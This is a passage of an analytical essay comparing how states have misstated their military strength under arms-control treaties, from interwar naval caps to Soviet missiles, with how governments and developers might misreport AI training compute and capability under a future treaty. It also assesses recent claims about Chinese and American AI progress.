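Once a cap is in force, each ton a country declares counts against its allowance. The Washington treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each, and the 1930 London treaty also capped each navy's total cruiser tonnage. That left Japan with about 51,000 tons for new light cruisers, enough for six ships of 8,500 tons.

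Japan told the other signatories that its new Mogami-class cruisers would displace 8,500 tons. The finished ships displaced around 11,000. Six ships of that size would have needed 66,000 tons, so an honest declaration would have allowed Japan only four. Part of the excess was accidental, because Japanese designers often underestimated how much their ships would weigh, but the Mogami design exceeded 8,500 tons from the start. British naval architects suspected this from the ships' armament, and Japanese records confirmed it after 1945.

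Italy's heavy cruisers also exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, and the British found out by luck. In August 1936 an explosion damaged the cruiser Gorizia off Tangier, and it went to Gibraltar for repairs. While it was in dry dock there, British engineers could see that it was roughly a tenth over the limit.

North Korea's record leaves open whether states declare too little because an agreement binds them or because they fear attack. These cases help answer that question. Japan and Italy faced no threat of attack over their overweight cruisers. They understated the tonnage because a lower figure let them have more or better ships within the treaty limits.

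Germany is an even closer comparison. In 1935 it agreed with Britain to keep its fleet to 35% of British tonnage, and it later accepted a limit of 35,000 tons per battleship. It told the British that its new battleship Bismarck displaced 35,000 tons, but the ship actually displaced about 41,700, which the British learned only during the war. So in the late 1930s Germany misled the same foreign audience in both directions, exaggerating its air force, which no agreement capped, and understating the size of its battleships, which were capped. The comparison isn't perfect, because crowds can watch aircraft fly past but cannot see what a ship weighs.

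A state may still hide its strength after an arms limit ends. Japan left the naval treaties at the end of 1936 and began building the Yamato class, the largest battleships in the world, with 18-inch guns. Although the treaty limits no longer applied, Japan hid the ships' size and armament until well into the war. It could not outbuild the United States, so it hoped to have bigger guns before the Americans thought of matching them.

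### Khrushchev's missiles

No treaty limited long-range missiles in the late 1950s, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated freely. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. In January 1959 Khrushchev announced serial production of intercontinental missiles. That November he told journalists that one factory he had visited had made 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year.

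In *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1966), Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush found that Khrushchev mostly avoided saying in these statements how many intercontinental missiles were ready to fire. The boast about the factory, for instance, did not give the rockets' range. Western analysts supplied the missing details themselves, and some in the United States predicted 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years.

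At the end of 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful of launch pads for intercontinental missiles, despite its boasts about them. American satellites had begun photographing Soviet territory in August 1960, and by September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. In October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far ahead. The Soviet boasts had also helped to justify a large American missile programme, which left the Soviet Union further behind.

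A paper in the Reagan Library suggests that Soviet leaders always disguised their strength, "when weak, feigning strength; when strong, feigning parity". The claim about feigning strength fits Khrushchev, but the claim about feigning parity is harder to support, since Soviet negotiators in the following decade mostly gave no figures, and those they finally gave were about right. The paper acknowledges that little published work had connected Soviet deployments and statements to a programme of deception.

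### From silence to inspected figures

At the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, from 1969 to 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union used American figures to discuss Soviet forces. American participants recalled a Soviet general asking them not to describe Soviet weapons in front of Soviet civilian diplomats. Soviet secrecy therefore protected the military from civilian officials at home as well as from Washington, which could already count missile silos from space.

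Submarines were an exception where the baseline effect appeared again. The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 missile launchers on modern submarines, but it had to retire an older launcher for each one it added beyond a baseline of those already operational or under construction. According to American accounts, the Soviet side claimed a baseline of 768, the Americans thought the number was closer to 640, and the two sides settled on 740.

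| Baseline | Older launchers to retire before reaching 950 |
|---|---|
| 640 (American figure) | 310 |
| 740 (agreed figure) | 210 |
| 768 (Soviet figure) | 182 |

The Soviet claim would have let the Soviet Union keep 128 more older launchers than the American one. It may have been sincere, because satellites could not see into the construction halls and the two sides could disagree in good faith about when a submarine was "under construction".

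Countries do not always gain from a high baseline. At talks in Vienna on forces in central Europe, the proposed limit was 700,000 ground troops for each alliance. In 1976 the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact declared 805,000, while NATO estimated that the Pact had about 960,000. The Pact would have had to withdraw 105,000 troops by its own figure and about 260,000 by NATO's. The two sides never settled the difference, which came partly from disagreement over whom to count, and the talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

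A country's incentive to declare more or fewer weapons therefore depends on how the treaty sets its limits. If the treaty freezes each country at a share of what it has, a country that declares more can keep more. If every country must come down to the same number, or to zero, declaring more only increases what the country has to give up.

In the second strategic arms treaty, signed in 1979, the Soviet Union formally declared its forces for the first time. The agreed data base listed 2,504 Soviet missile launchers and heavy bombers and 2,283 American ones. The treaty would have set an initial ceiling of 2,400 for each side, so Moscow was admitting it would have to scrap at least 104. It had a reason to declare fewer, but the Americans could count silos, submarines and bombers from space and would have noticed an undercount. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, though both governments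 largely kept to its limits for several years.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty went further and banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Each side declared how many it had and where they were, and in the summer of 1988 American inspectors checked the figures at more than 100 Soviet sites. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

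The inspectors could check only the places on the list. In March 1990 East Germany's government, which had lost its hold on power the previous autumn, revealed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them too, and the three countries held more than 70 in total. Moscow had declared and destroyed 239. It said it had transferred the three countries' missiles before signing the treaty and so did not have to declare them. American officials accused Moscow of bad faith.

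| Case | Limit at the time | Audience | Error | How others found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German military aviation, 1919–35 | Ban | Allied inspectors and governments | Too low | Inspectors' suspicions, then captured records |
| German air strength, 1935 | None, but Hitler proposed parity | British ministers | Too high | Captured records |
| Progress on Mutsu, 1921 | About to be set from existing strength | United States and Britain | Too high by 2% at most | Known at the time |
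| Japanese cruiser tonnage, 1930s | Cap in force | Treaty partners | Too low | Japanese records after 1945 |
| Italian cruiser tonnage, 1930s | Cap in force | Treaty partners | Too low | Repairs at Gibraltar |
| Bismarck's tonnage, late 1930s | Cap in force | Britain | Too low | Wartime intelligence |
| Soviet long-range missiles, 1957–61 | None | United States and its allies | Too high | Satellites |
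| Soviet submarine launchers, 1972 | About to be set from existing strength | United States | Perhaps too high | Never settled |
| Warsaw Pact troops, 1976 | Equal ceiling under negotiation | NATO | Probably too low | Never settled |
| Soviet launchers and bombers, 1979 | Equal ceiling about to begin | United States | About right | Satellites |
| Soviet SS-23 missiles, 1987 | Ban about to begin | United States | Too low, by omission | East Germany's disclosure |

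### Cases nobody discovered

The proven misstatements in the table were often discovered by accident or because a government fell. Two of the entries might be missing if Gorizia had not caught fire near a British dockyard and East Germany had lasted another decade. A country that successfully lied to its treaty partners, kept its archives closed and never lost a war would look the same in the historical record as an honest one.

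The missing cases probably include more understatements than overstatements. A country that claims missiles it doesn't have must withstand years of close scrutiny from frightened rivals, while a country that hides a weapon only has to prevent its discovery. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a vast secret programme to make them. Western governments suspected this but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

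Uneven discovery could badly distort the historical record. In an invented example, governments make 20 serious overstatements and 20 serious understatements, and outsiders eventually discover 80% of the overstatements but only 30% of the understatements. Historians would then know of 16 overstatements and 6 understatements. They might conclude that governments exaggerate nearly three times as often as they conceal, even though governments do both equally often.

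Honest declarations are also easy to overlook, because few people write books about navies that reported their cruisers' weight accurately. The table therefore cannot show how often great powers misstate their strength. It is better evidence of whether they overstate or understate it, because the comparison between Germany's aircraft and its battleships does not depend on how many other lies are undiscovered.

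## Which AI claims can be checked, and what current claims show

Outsiders could catch some false claims about AI much more easily than others. Some claims concern inputs, meaning chips, data centres and training compute, and others concern what a released model can do. Claims about unreleased models are the hardest to check. An official can make all three kinds in one sentence, for example by saying that a country has a million chips, the best public chatbot and something much better in the laboratory.

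### What outsiders and inspectors can check

Inputs leave the most physical evidence. A rival can use power supplies and chip sales to estimate roughly how much computing a country could do, but it needs the chip owner's help to learn what the chips did.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the inspectors' job into two tasks. The first is to check the computing a state has declared, by confirming that its models came from the training runs it describes. The second is to look for undeclared computing, which could be in a known data centre or in one nobody has found.

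*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting" for known data centres. The owner keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors rerun some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. The owner then has to show that the chips had too little time left for a forbidden run.

The accounting of chip use would have to be very precise. Suppose State A declares 10,000 chips, each doing about 10^15 operations per second, and inspectors check a period of 90 days. In that time the chips could do about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. A run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would need only 1.3% of this, so inspectors would have to account for almost 99% of the chips' time to rule one out. Baker and colleagues aim to catch bigger violations, involving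 thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 of State A's chips running for two months would exceed the treaty's limit about tenfold.

Scher and Thiergart propose finding undeclared computing by tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make the chips and developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. Inspectors could start at once by counting chips and installing cameras. The time a future chip takes to respond to servers around the world might show roughly where it is, though anyone who extracted its secret key could fake its location. Harack and colleagues add that the supply of chips is finite, so each one that inspectors account for leaves fewer for a hidden project. This would not hold if a secret factory were making more chips.

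Baker and colleagues list six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. These need more research, and until that is done a determined state could probably get around them. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could use these much sooner, but their effectiveness would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

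Claims about released models are easier to test because anyone can use the models. Some of these models are open-weight, meaning the developer has published the numbers that make the model work, so outsiders can run it on their own computers. Users would probably soon expose a false boast about such a model.

Still, Baker and colleagues explain why tests of public products would not be enough for a treaty. Such tests would miss large non-public uses, such as cyberattacks. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them a different model. And a test measures how a model behaves, while a cap on training compute concerns how the developer made it.

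Outsiders see only what the developer shows them of an unreleased model. Inspectors could learn more if a treaty gave them access. Scher and Thiergart think secure hardware could let both sides run agreed tests without revealing the model's weights, but inspectors would need to know that the model existed, that they had the right one, and that the tests were good. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can give a credible account of what one team is doing, but would struggle to show that no other team is doing something else.

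| Claim about | What outsiders can check alone | What inspectors could add | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Buildings, power, chip sales | Chip counts, records of use | Hidden chips, small violations |
| Released models | Performance on tests | Training history | Abilities the tests missed |
| Unreleased models | Results the developer publishes | Tests of models it declares | Models it does not declare |

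### Floors and ceilings

It is usually easier to prove that a capability exists than that it does not. A state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, which Harack and colleagues compare to proving that you have nuclear weapons by exploding one. But nothing can prove the upper limit of what a state could do, because a model that fails a test may have had poor instructions, too little computing time or the wrong tools, or its developer may have wanted it to fail.

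Tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, illustrate the difference. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American government bodies that evaluate AI models, reports K3's results on 41 tasks that involved attacking software flaws. K3 never achieved the most serious result, making the target run any code the attacker likes. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

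If K3 had a 7% chance of succeeding at each task, it would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 41 (0.93^41 ≈ 0.05). So the result does not rule out a success rate of several percent, even on the same test. Better instructions might raise the rate further.

In another test, K3 had ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack once, which shows that it is capable of doing so. The average does not establish the upper limit of K3's ability, because the testers limited how much text it could process in each attempt. The British institute has acknowledged that its methods probably slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do at their best.

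A developer can also prove that a model has at least a certain level of ability without letting anyone else use it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three preprints the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Anyone can run that code without access to the model, and if it passes, the theorem is true whether or not they trust OpenAI.

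But a correct proof can look the same whether it took ten dollars of computing or a million, and whether or not a mathematician suggested the crucial step. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. If so, the model needed little help and OpenAI posted results on about 9% of the problems, but neither fact could be worked out from the proofs alone. The proofs firmly establish only the minimum that OpenAI as a whole can do, including its staff and computers.

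Mathematical ability is unusually easy to demonstrate because a proof is harmless and stays valid after others read it. The minister who claims to be able to break into any military network has a harder task, because B would learn from a demonstration what to repair. A cryptographic commitment, which Harack and colleagues describe as a short string that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them, would partly solve this problem. A could describe a flaw in a file, publish the string now, and release the file a year later, once the flaw no longer mattered. This would prove that A had known of the flaw at the earlier date, but B would have no reason to be impressed until the file came out.

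Limits on inputs such as chips are a substitute for a limit on capability. Inspectors can at least compare the number of chips they have found with an estimate of how many exist, but there is no comparable total for capability. Input limits work less well as training methods improve, and developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer.

### Access and secrecy

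Inspectors need more access to check more claims, but that access may also help a rival plan an attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this tradeoff is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit weapons. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the first state will keep to a deal without inspections if

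(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other state detects the work before it succeeds. S is the most the deal can offer for compliance, G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if it were punished, and k is the cost of the work.

Suppose λ is 10%, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. Secret work is then worth 8, and the deal holds only if τ is at least one third. If satellites and spies detect cheating only 20% of the time, the state will cheat. Inspectors might raise τ to 60%, which would be enough if nothing else changed. But they might also learn where the state's defences are weak, and their government might then prefer attacking to keeping the deal. If every level of access either allows too little inspection to deter cheating or reveals too much to be safe, no deal is possible.

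Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms races between the world wars. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them partly because they would expose the weakness of its own forces. Coe and Vaynman think limits on large warships succeeded because spies could check them without inspections. Spies could check the number of ships more easily than their size, as shown by the Bismarck, which was heavier than the limits allowed.

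Harack and colleagues note that verification could also expose a bluff by accident, so a state that refuses inspectors may have less than its rivals think.

The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, considers how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and the more deeply the technology is embedded, the more they see that has nothing to do with the treaty. Missile silos are easy to recognise and stay where they are, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and may be in a factory full of trade secrets.

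*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI between these two. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, points out that a large training cluster is a visible industrial plant, but the same chips may serve a chatbot company in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. Inspectors who checked one training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works.

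Daley proposes separating the signal of compliance from the secret. An inspected state should be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore the rest. This would suit State A, which wants to keep its new training method from B. Ideally, A's chips would prove only that the run stayed under the cap.

Harack and colleagues describe how this might work. A's equipment would make cryptographic commitments to the data and code it used. A would later supply the originals to a neutral data centre, whose computers would check that they matched the commitments and that the run had obeyed the rules. B would receive only the result. Harack and colleagues think such a system could be ready within a few years, given serious effort. Daley is more doubtful that anyone can keep the rest of A's information secret from a hostile state, because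 even a narrow answer reveals something when B combines it with other evidence. A series of reports that each run was legal, for example, might reveal how often A trains new models. AI also helps B draw such inferences, so better monitoring technology could make A less willing to accept monitoring.

No instrument can determine how much remaining doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that would have needed inspections.

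### DeepSeek's costs and American chips

Outsiders have been able to test several recent claims without inspectors. In one of the best known, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in its December 2024 technical report that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, using about 2.79 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this came to about $5.6 million.

Outsiders can partly check these figures with a standard approximation:

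training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Active parameters are the weights a model uses on each piece of text, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, DeepSeek's V3 needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, used the same method to estimate that DeepSeek needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which fits the number DeepSeek disclosed. The check is only partly independent, because anyone can count the parameters in the published weights but the token count comes from DeepSeek.

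DeepSeek had reasons to choose these facts. A low cost made it look efficient to customers, and the H800 was a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy American export rules. The stated cost was probably about right for the final training run, but it left out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek said at the time. It was also based on the price of renting the chips, which is much lower than the cost of buying them. The statement may have been entirely true, but people who took $5.6 million to be the whole cost of developing V3 greatly underestimated that cost.

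The dispute has since moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 American officials worried that some Chinese companies had obtained the chips through subsidiaries abroad. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of getting servers with Blackwell GB300 chips and using some in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), he also said that Moonshot had copied abilities from an American model by training K3 on that model's answers. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment.

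Kratsios published no technical evidence, but some appeared four months later. Developers fill a new model with random numbers before training it, and the pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them. Unemployment Labs recovered traces of those numbers from published weights and searched for hardware that would reproduce them. Its method identified the right hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. Six models, including K3 and DeepSeek's V4, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group released from April 2026 onwards matched Blackwell chips far too closely for chance to explain.

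This supports Kratsios's claim about the type of chip. It does not show where the chips were, whether anyone broke the law, or whether Moonshot copied an American model. It does not strictly prove that the chips that created the starting numbers also did the training. The finding does not extend to every leading Chinese developer, because the newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent matched Nvidia's older Hopper generation.

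The method also cannot test DeepSeek's earlier statement about which Hopper chips it had used. The H800 leaves the same traces as the stronger H100, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. V3's weights therefore cannot be used to tell the two chips apart, which was the distinction that mattered most to Washington.

Published weights don't allow estimates precise enough to enforce a cap. Unemployment Labs' best estimate is that K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, but its full range is 1,000 to 8,000 chips.

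### How many chips Huawei makes

American officials want to show that export controls are working, which gives them a reason to make China's chip industry look small. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026.

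Either Huawei's output has grown more than sevenfold in a year, or Kessler's figure was too low, or the two estimates count different things. Some Huawei chips combine two pieces of silicon, so one estimate might count chips and the other pieces. Without a good count for 2025, we can conclude only that the American claim may have been an understatement.

Somala and Bye expect Nvidia to make about 6 million chips in 2026. Huawei's main chip this year has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, while Nvidia's B300 has about 3.5 times the power of an H100. The two companies' output would then be:

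- Huawei: 1.5 million × 0.5 = 0.75 million H100 equivalents
- Nvidia: 6 million × 3.5 = 21 million H100 equivalents

On these rounded figures, Nvidia produces 28 times as much computing power as Huawei. Somala and Bye estimate roughly 25 times. A Chinese official could truthfully say that Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia and still give listeners much too favourable an impression. Bessent's remark that China's chip effort was "probably many years behind" is closer to the evidence, since Somala and Bye put Huawei about four years behind in both the power of its chips and total output.

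Huawei makes both bold and modest claims about its AI chips. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. This is plausible because the US government keeps Nvidia's best chips out of the country, but Huawei also said that Nvidia's market share is hard to measure. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. That admission may also help Huawei, since a shortage suggests that customers want its chips.

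Modest claims can also overstate capability. In June 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily that the United States had exaggerated the company's achievements and that Huawei's chips were still a generation behind. By Somala and Bye's measure, Huawei's best chip in 2026 is weaker than an Nvidia chip from two generations ago. If the gap was similar when Ren spoke, he understated it.

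### How far China is behind

Most official American measurements of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. But CAISI is also meant to help "secure and advance American leadership in AI". In November 2025 it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American ones. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Finke's estimate of the American lead is similar, at about seven months.

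In the joint tests of K3 in July, the strongest American models reached step 28.5 of the network attack on average, compared with 17 for K3. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the report as evidence that the United States still led. The tests support his claim for cyberattacks, but they were preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score rested on one set of 41 tasks. The tests also showed rapid progress, since the previous month's best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, had reached only step 11.

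Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British institute had already found that the gap in cyber ability between open-weight and closed models narrowed during 2026. The open-weight models the institute tested were Chinese. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with these Chinese models.

By November, other American officials were arguing the opposite of what Lutnick had. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote in a joint report with the House committee on China that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. The committees wanted new rules on the use of Chinese AI and spending on American alternatives, so they had a reason to make China look strong. Much of their case rested on an American developer's report in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about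 as well as Mythos Preview. Five months before that report, Mythos Preview's American developer had judged it too dangerous to release.

That evidence points to a lag of about five months in one field, which is less than six but not parity. The comparison also came from a developer judging a foreign competitor. But the committee limited its claim to certain areas, and a five-month lead may not be safe when the model's weights are free to download. The committee's wording is more alarming than the difference between five months and six warrants, but it is not clearly false.

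Chinese claims use a different measure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which has an interest in showing that American export controls have failed. Even if the figure is accurate, the lag could still be several months. Suppose one model solves 97% of a set of problems and another solves 94%. The scores differ by about 3%, but the second model fails twice as often and may take months to catch up. A government can therefore make the same gap look small by quoting test scores, or large by quoting time or failure rates.

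| Claim | Speaker's interest | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2024: V3's final run cost $5.6 million | To look efficient | Probably about right, but far too low as a total cost |
| Kessler, 2025: Huawei can make at most 200,000 AI chips | To show that export controls work | Perhaps too low |
| Kratsios, July 2026: Moonshot used Blackwell chips | To justify stricter controls | Probably right about the chips |
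| Lutnick, July 2026: American models still lead | To show American success | About right for released models |
| Xu, autumn 2026: Huawei outsells Nvidia in China | To attract customers | Unknown, but plausible |
| China Daily, October 2026: the gap is about 3% | To show that China has caught up | Unknown, because it depends on the measure |
| House committees, November 2026: the six-month lead has gone in cybersecurity | To win support for new rules | Slightly exaggerated at most |

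American officials err in different directions about China's progress in AI. Those responsible for export controls and for promoting American AI have tended to describe China as further behind, while those who want new restrictions have stressed how close it is. Any of them could be sincere, since an official who has spent a year on a problem may come to believe the evidence that best supports their position.

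All these measures of the national lead also leave out most unreleased models. CAISI compared V4 Pro with other models that were already public, but OpenAI's mathematics papers came from an unreleased model. If American developers hold back more than Chinese ones do, the true American lead is larger than the measured one. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. If it did, foreign governments would lose much of their best evidence about what Chinese AI can do.

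## Which way official AI claims are likely to err

Under a cap on training compute, official claims about AI would probably err in both directions at once, too low about computation and too high about much else. This forecast rests on three premises:

1. Penalties fall on states that others can prove have exceeded the cap.
2. A demonstration proves the least a state can do (its floor) but never the most (its ceiling), so understatement is harder to expose than overstatement.
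3. A state can deter its rivals with strengths that the agreement does not count.

If all three premises hold, governments will tend to underreport whatever the agreement limits, publicly exaggerate the strengths it doesn't count, and say as little as possible about unreleased models. Each premise has exceptions, so the forecast depends on the stage of the agreement and on who is speaking.

No existing agreement could test any of this, and some formal models of the AI race do not address it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing AI at a normal pace and rushing. The model assumes that both countries have the same information, so neither has anything to misrepresent.

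### What a cap would punish

Suppose State A has used more training compute than its treaty allows. In *Part III* of a study of tamper-resistant AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) assume that if states can detect a violation, they can deter it by threatening to retaliate. Under that assumption, A has a reason to declare less than it used. But if A is well below the cap, it would gain little by declaring a false figure, and doing so would turn a legal programme into a breach.

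Most declarations would therefore probably be accurate, and most of the inaccurate ones would be too low. Suppose ten countries each declare 100 units of compute. If eight are honest and two have really used 200, the declared total is 1,000 and the true total is 1,200.

A state understating its AI training would probably omit whole training runs rather than misreport their size. Under the naval treaties, Japan and Germany declared some warships to be roughly 15 to 25% lighter than they were, and that much extra weight allows noticeably better guns or armour. But a training run 20% over the cap would probably produce a model hardly better than a legal one, so a state willing to cheat would want to exceed the cap several times over. It would find it easier to leave out a run that large than to falsify the size of one that inspectors were watching. North Korea's 2008 declaration, which left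 out enrichment, is therefore a closer precedent than Germany's understatement of the Bismarck's weight.

Some omissions would be honest. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November 2026 that at least two American customers of Nvidia had Chinese owners. If a treaty did not say which country should declare such chips, China could leave them out because they were in California, and the United States could leave them out because they belonged to Chinese companies. Each government could defend its figure, but their combined total would be too low.

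A state that cheats may also go unpunished. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. If A expected the same tolerance, it would have less reason to hide its cheating. But Germany kept its air rearmament secret until 1935, partly because Hitler feared that France would attack before it was finished. A state with the same fear might understate its compute even if the treaty's own penalties were weak.

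### Before signing, and when members review the cap

During negotiations the incentive can reverse. If allowances depend on what each country already has, a country gets a larger allowance by reporting a higher figure, as Japan and perhaps Britain understood in 1921. With AI, this would depend on how the limits are set. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits every country to 10^24 operations per training run, so no country could raise its limit by exaggerating its past runs.

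Later reviews of the cap would create further incentives. Finke discusses conditions for raising the cap, such as expert agreement that AI has become safer. Finke expects that companies with money at stake would work hard to satisfy any such condition, whatever its purpose, while others might work to keep the cap after it had stopped being useful. A leading state that wanted to train larger models would thus have a reason to overstate the safety of its current ones, and a follower that benefited from the cap would have a reason to exaggerate their danger.

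A state that wants to leave a treaty might exaggerate another country's capability to justify its withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a departing member to describe the extraordinary events that made it leave. For an AI treaty, Finke's representative example of such an event is a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. A government that wanted to leave would want that country to seem closer to catching up than it was.

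### Export controls as a partial test

American export controls already attach penalties to particular chips, so they offer some evidence about how people talk when possessing hardware is an offence. Moonshot stayed silent when the White House accused it of using banned Blackwell chips, as we would expect from the premises, though companies ignore reporters for many other reasons.

The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, put Ren Zhengfei's modest remarks about Huawei's chips on its front page, as Tom's Hardware reported in *'Our single chips still lag behind the US by a generation'*. That placement makes the remarks close to an official claim. Ren made them in an interview that included a question about the American crackdown on Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

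Ren was less modest about what Huawei could do with many chips at once. He said there was "no need to worry" about American restrictions, because clusters of chips could match the best foreign products. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Huawei CEO says China's chips trail US by one generation* (2025), Ren said that Huawei was improving performance by linking chips in this way, and his remarks were the first public comments by him or Huawei on the company's advanced chipmaking. In *Why is Huawei downplaying its chips?*, Thorbecke (2025) found Ren's messaging odd for the head of a technology company.

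This looks like the predicted pattern, with a low claim about the individual chip, which Washington regulates, and a high one about the whole system. But even Ren's low claim was probably too high, so a modest tone is little help in judging whether a claim is too high or too low. Ren also had Chinese readers to reassure, and might have said the same things without the American rules.

### Why understatement is harder to expose

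B can ask for a demonstration when A says that a model can do something, but has nothing to ask for when A says that it has no other models. This gap has mattered in nuclear inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recounts that the IAEA's older safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Each of the weapons programmes involved came to light or was abandoned before it produced a bomb.

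An AI inspectorate might have less time than a nuclear one. A secret enrichment plant needs months or years to make enough material for a weapon, but copying a finished model takes only hours. Daley argues that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run after someone has already copied the model, their discovery provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

Small deceptions are especially hard to detect. Aarne and Petrie propose checking AI chips for hidden tampering by closely examining a random sample of one in every thousand. If a government had secretly altered 1,000 chips, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If it had altered only ten, the chance would be about 1%.

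Understatements do get discovered in other ways. The published weights of Chinese models revealed which generation of Nvidia chip had created them, so a company that shows off a model may also expose the hardware behind it. Governments and developers have presumably noticed this, and any that had broken a compute cap would be foolish to publish the resulting model's weights. This is another reason to expect silence about the strongest systems.

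Employees can also reveal what official claims leave out. The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers to give them more reason to speak up. Governments could go further and pay them, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Legal protection would help most in countries where courts enforce it against the government, so understatement would probably remain safer for some members than for others.

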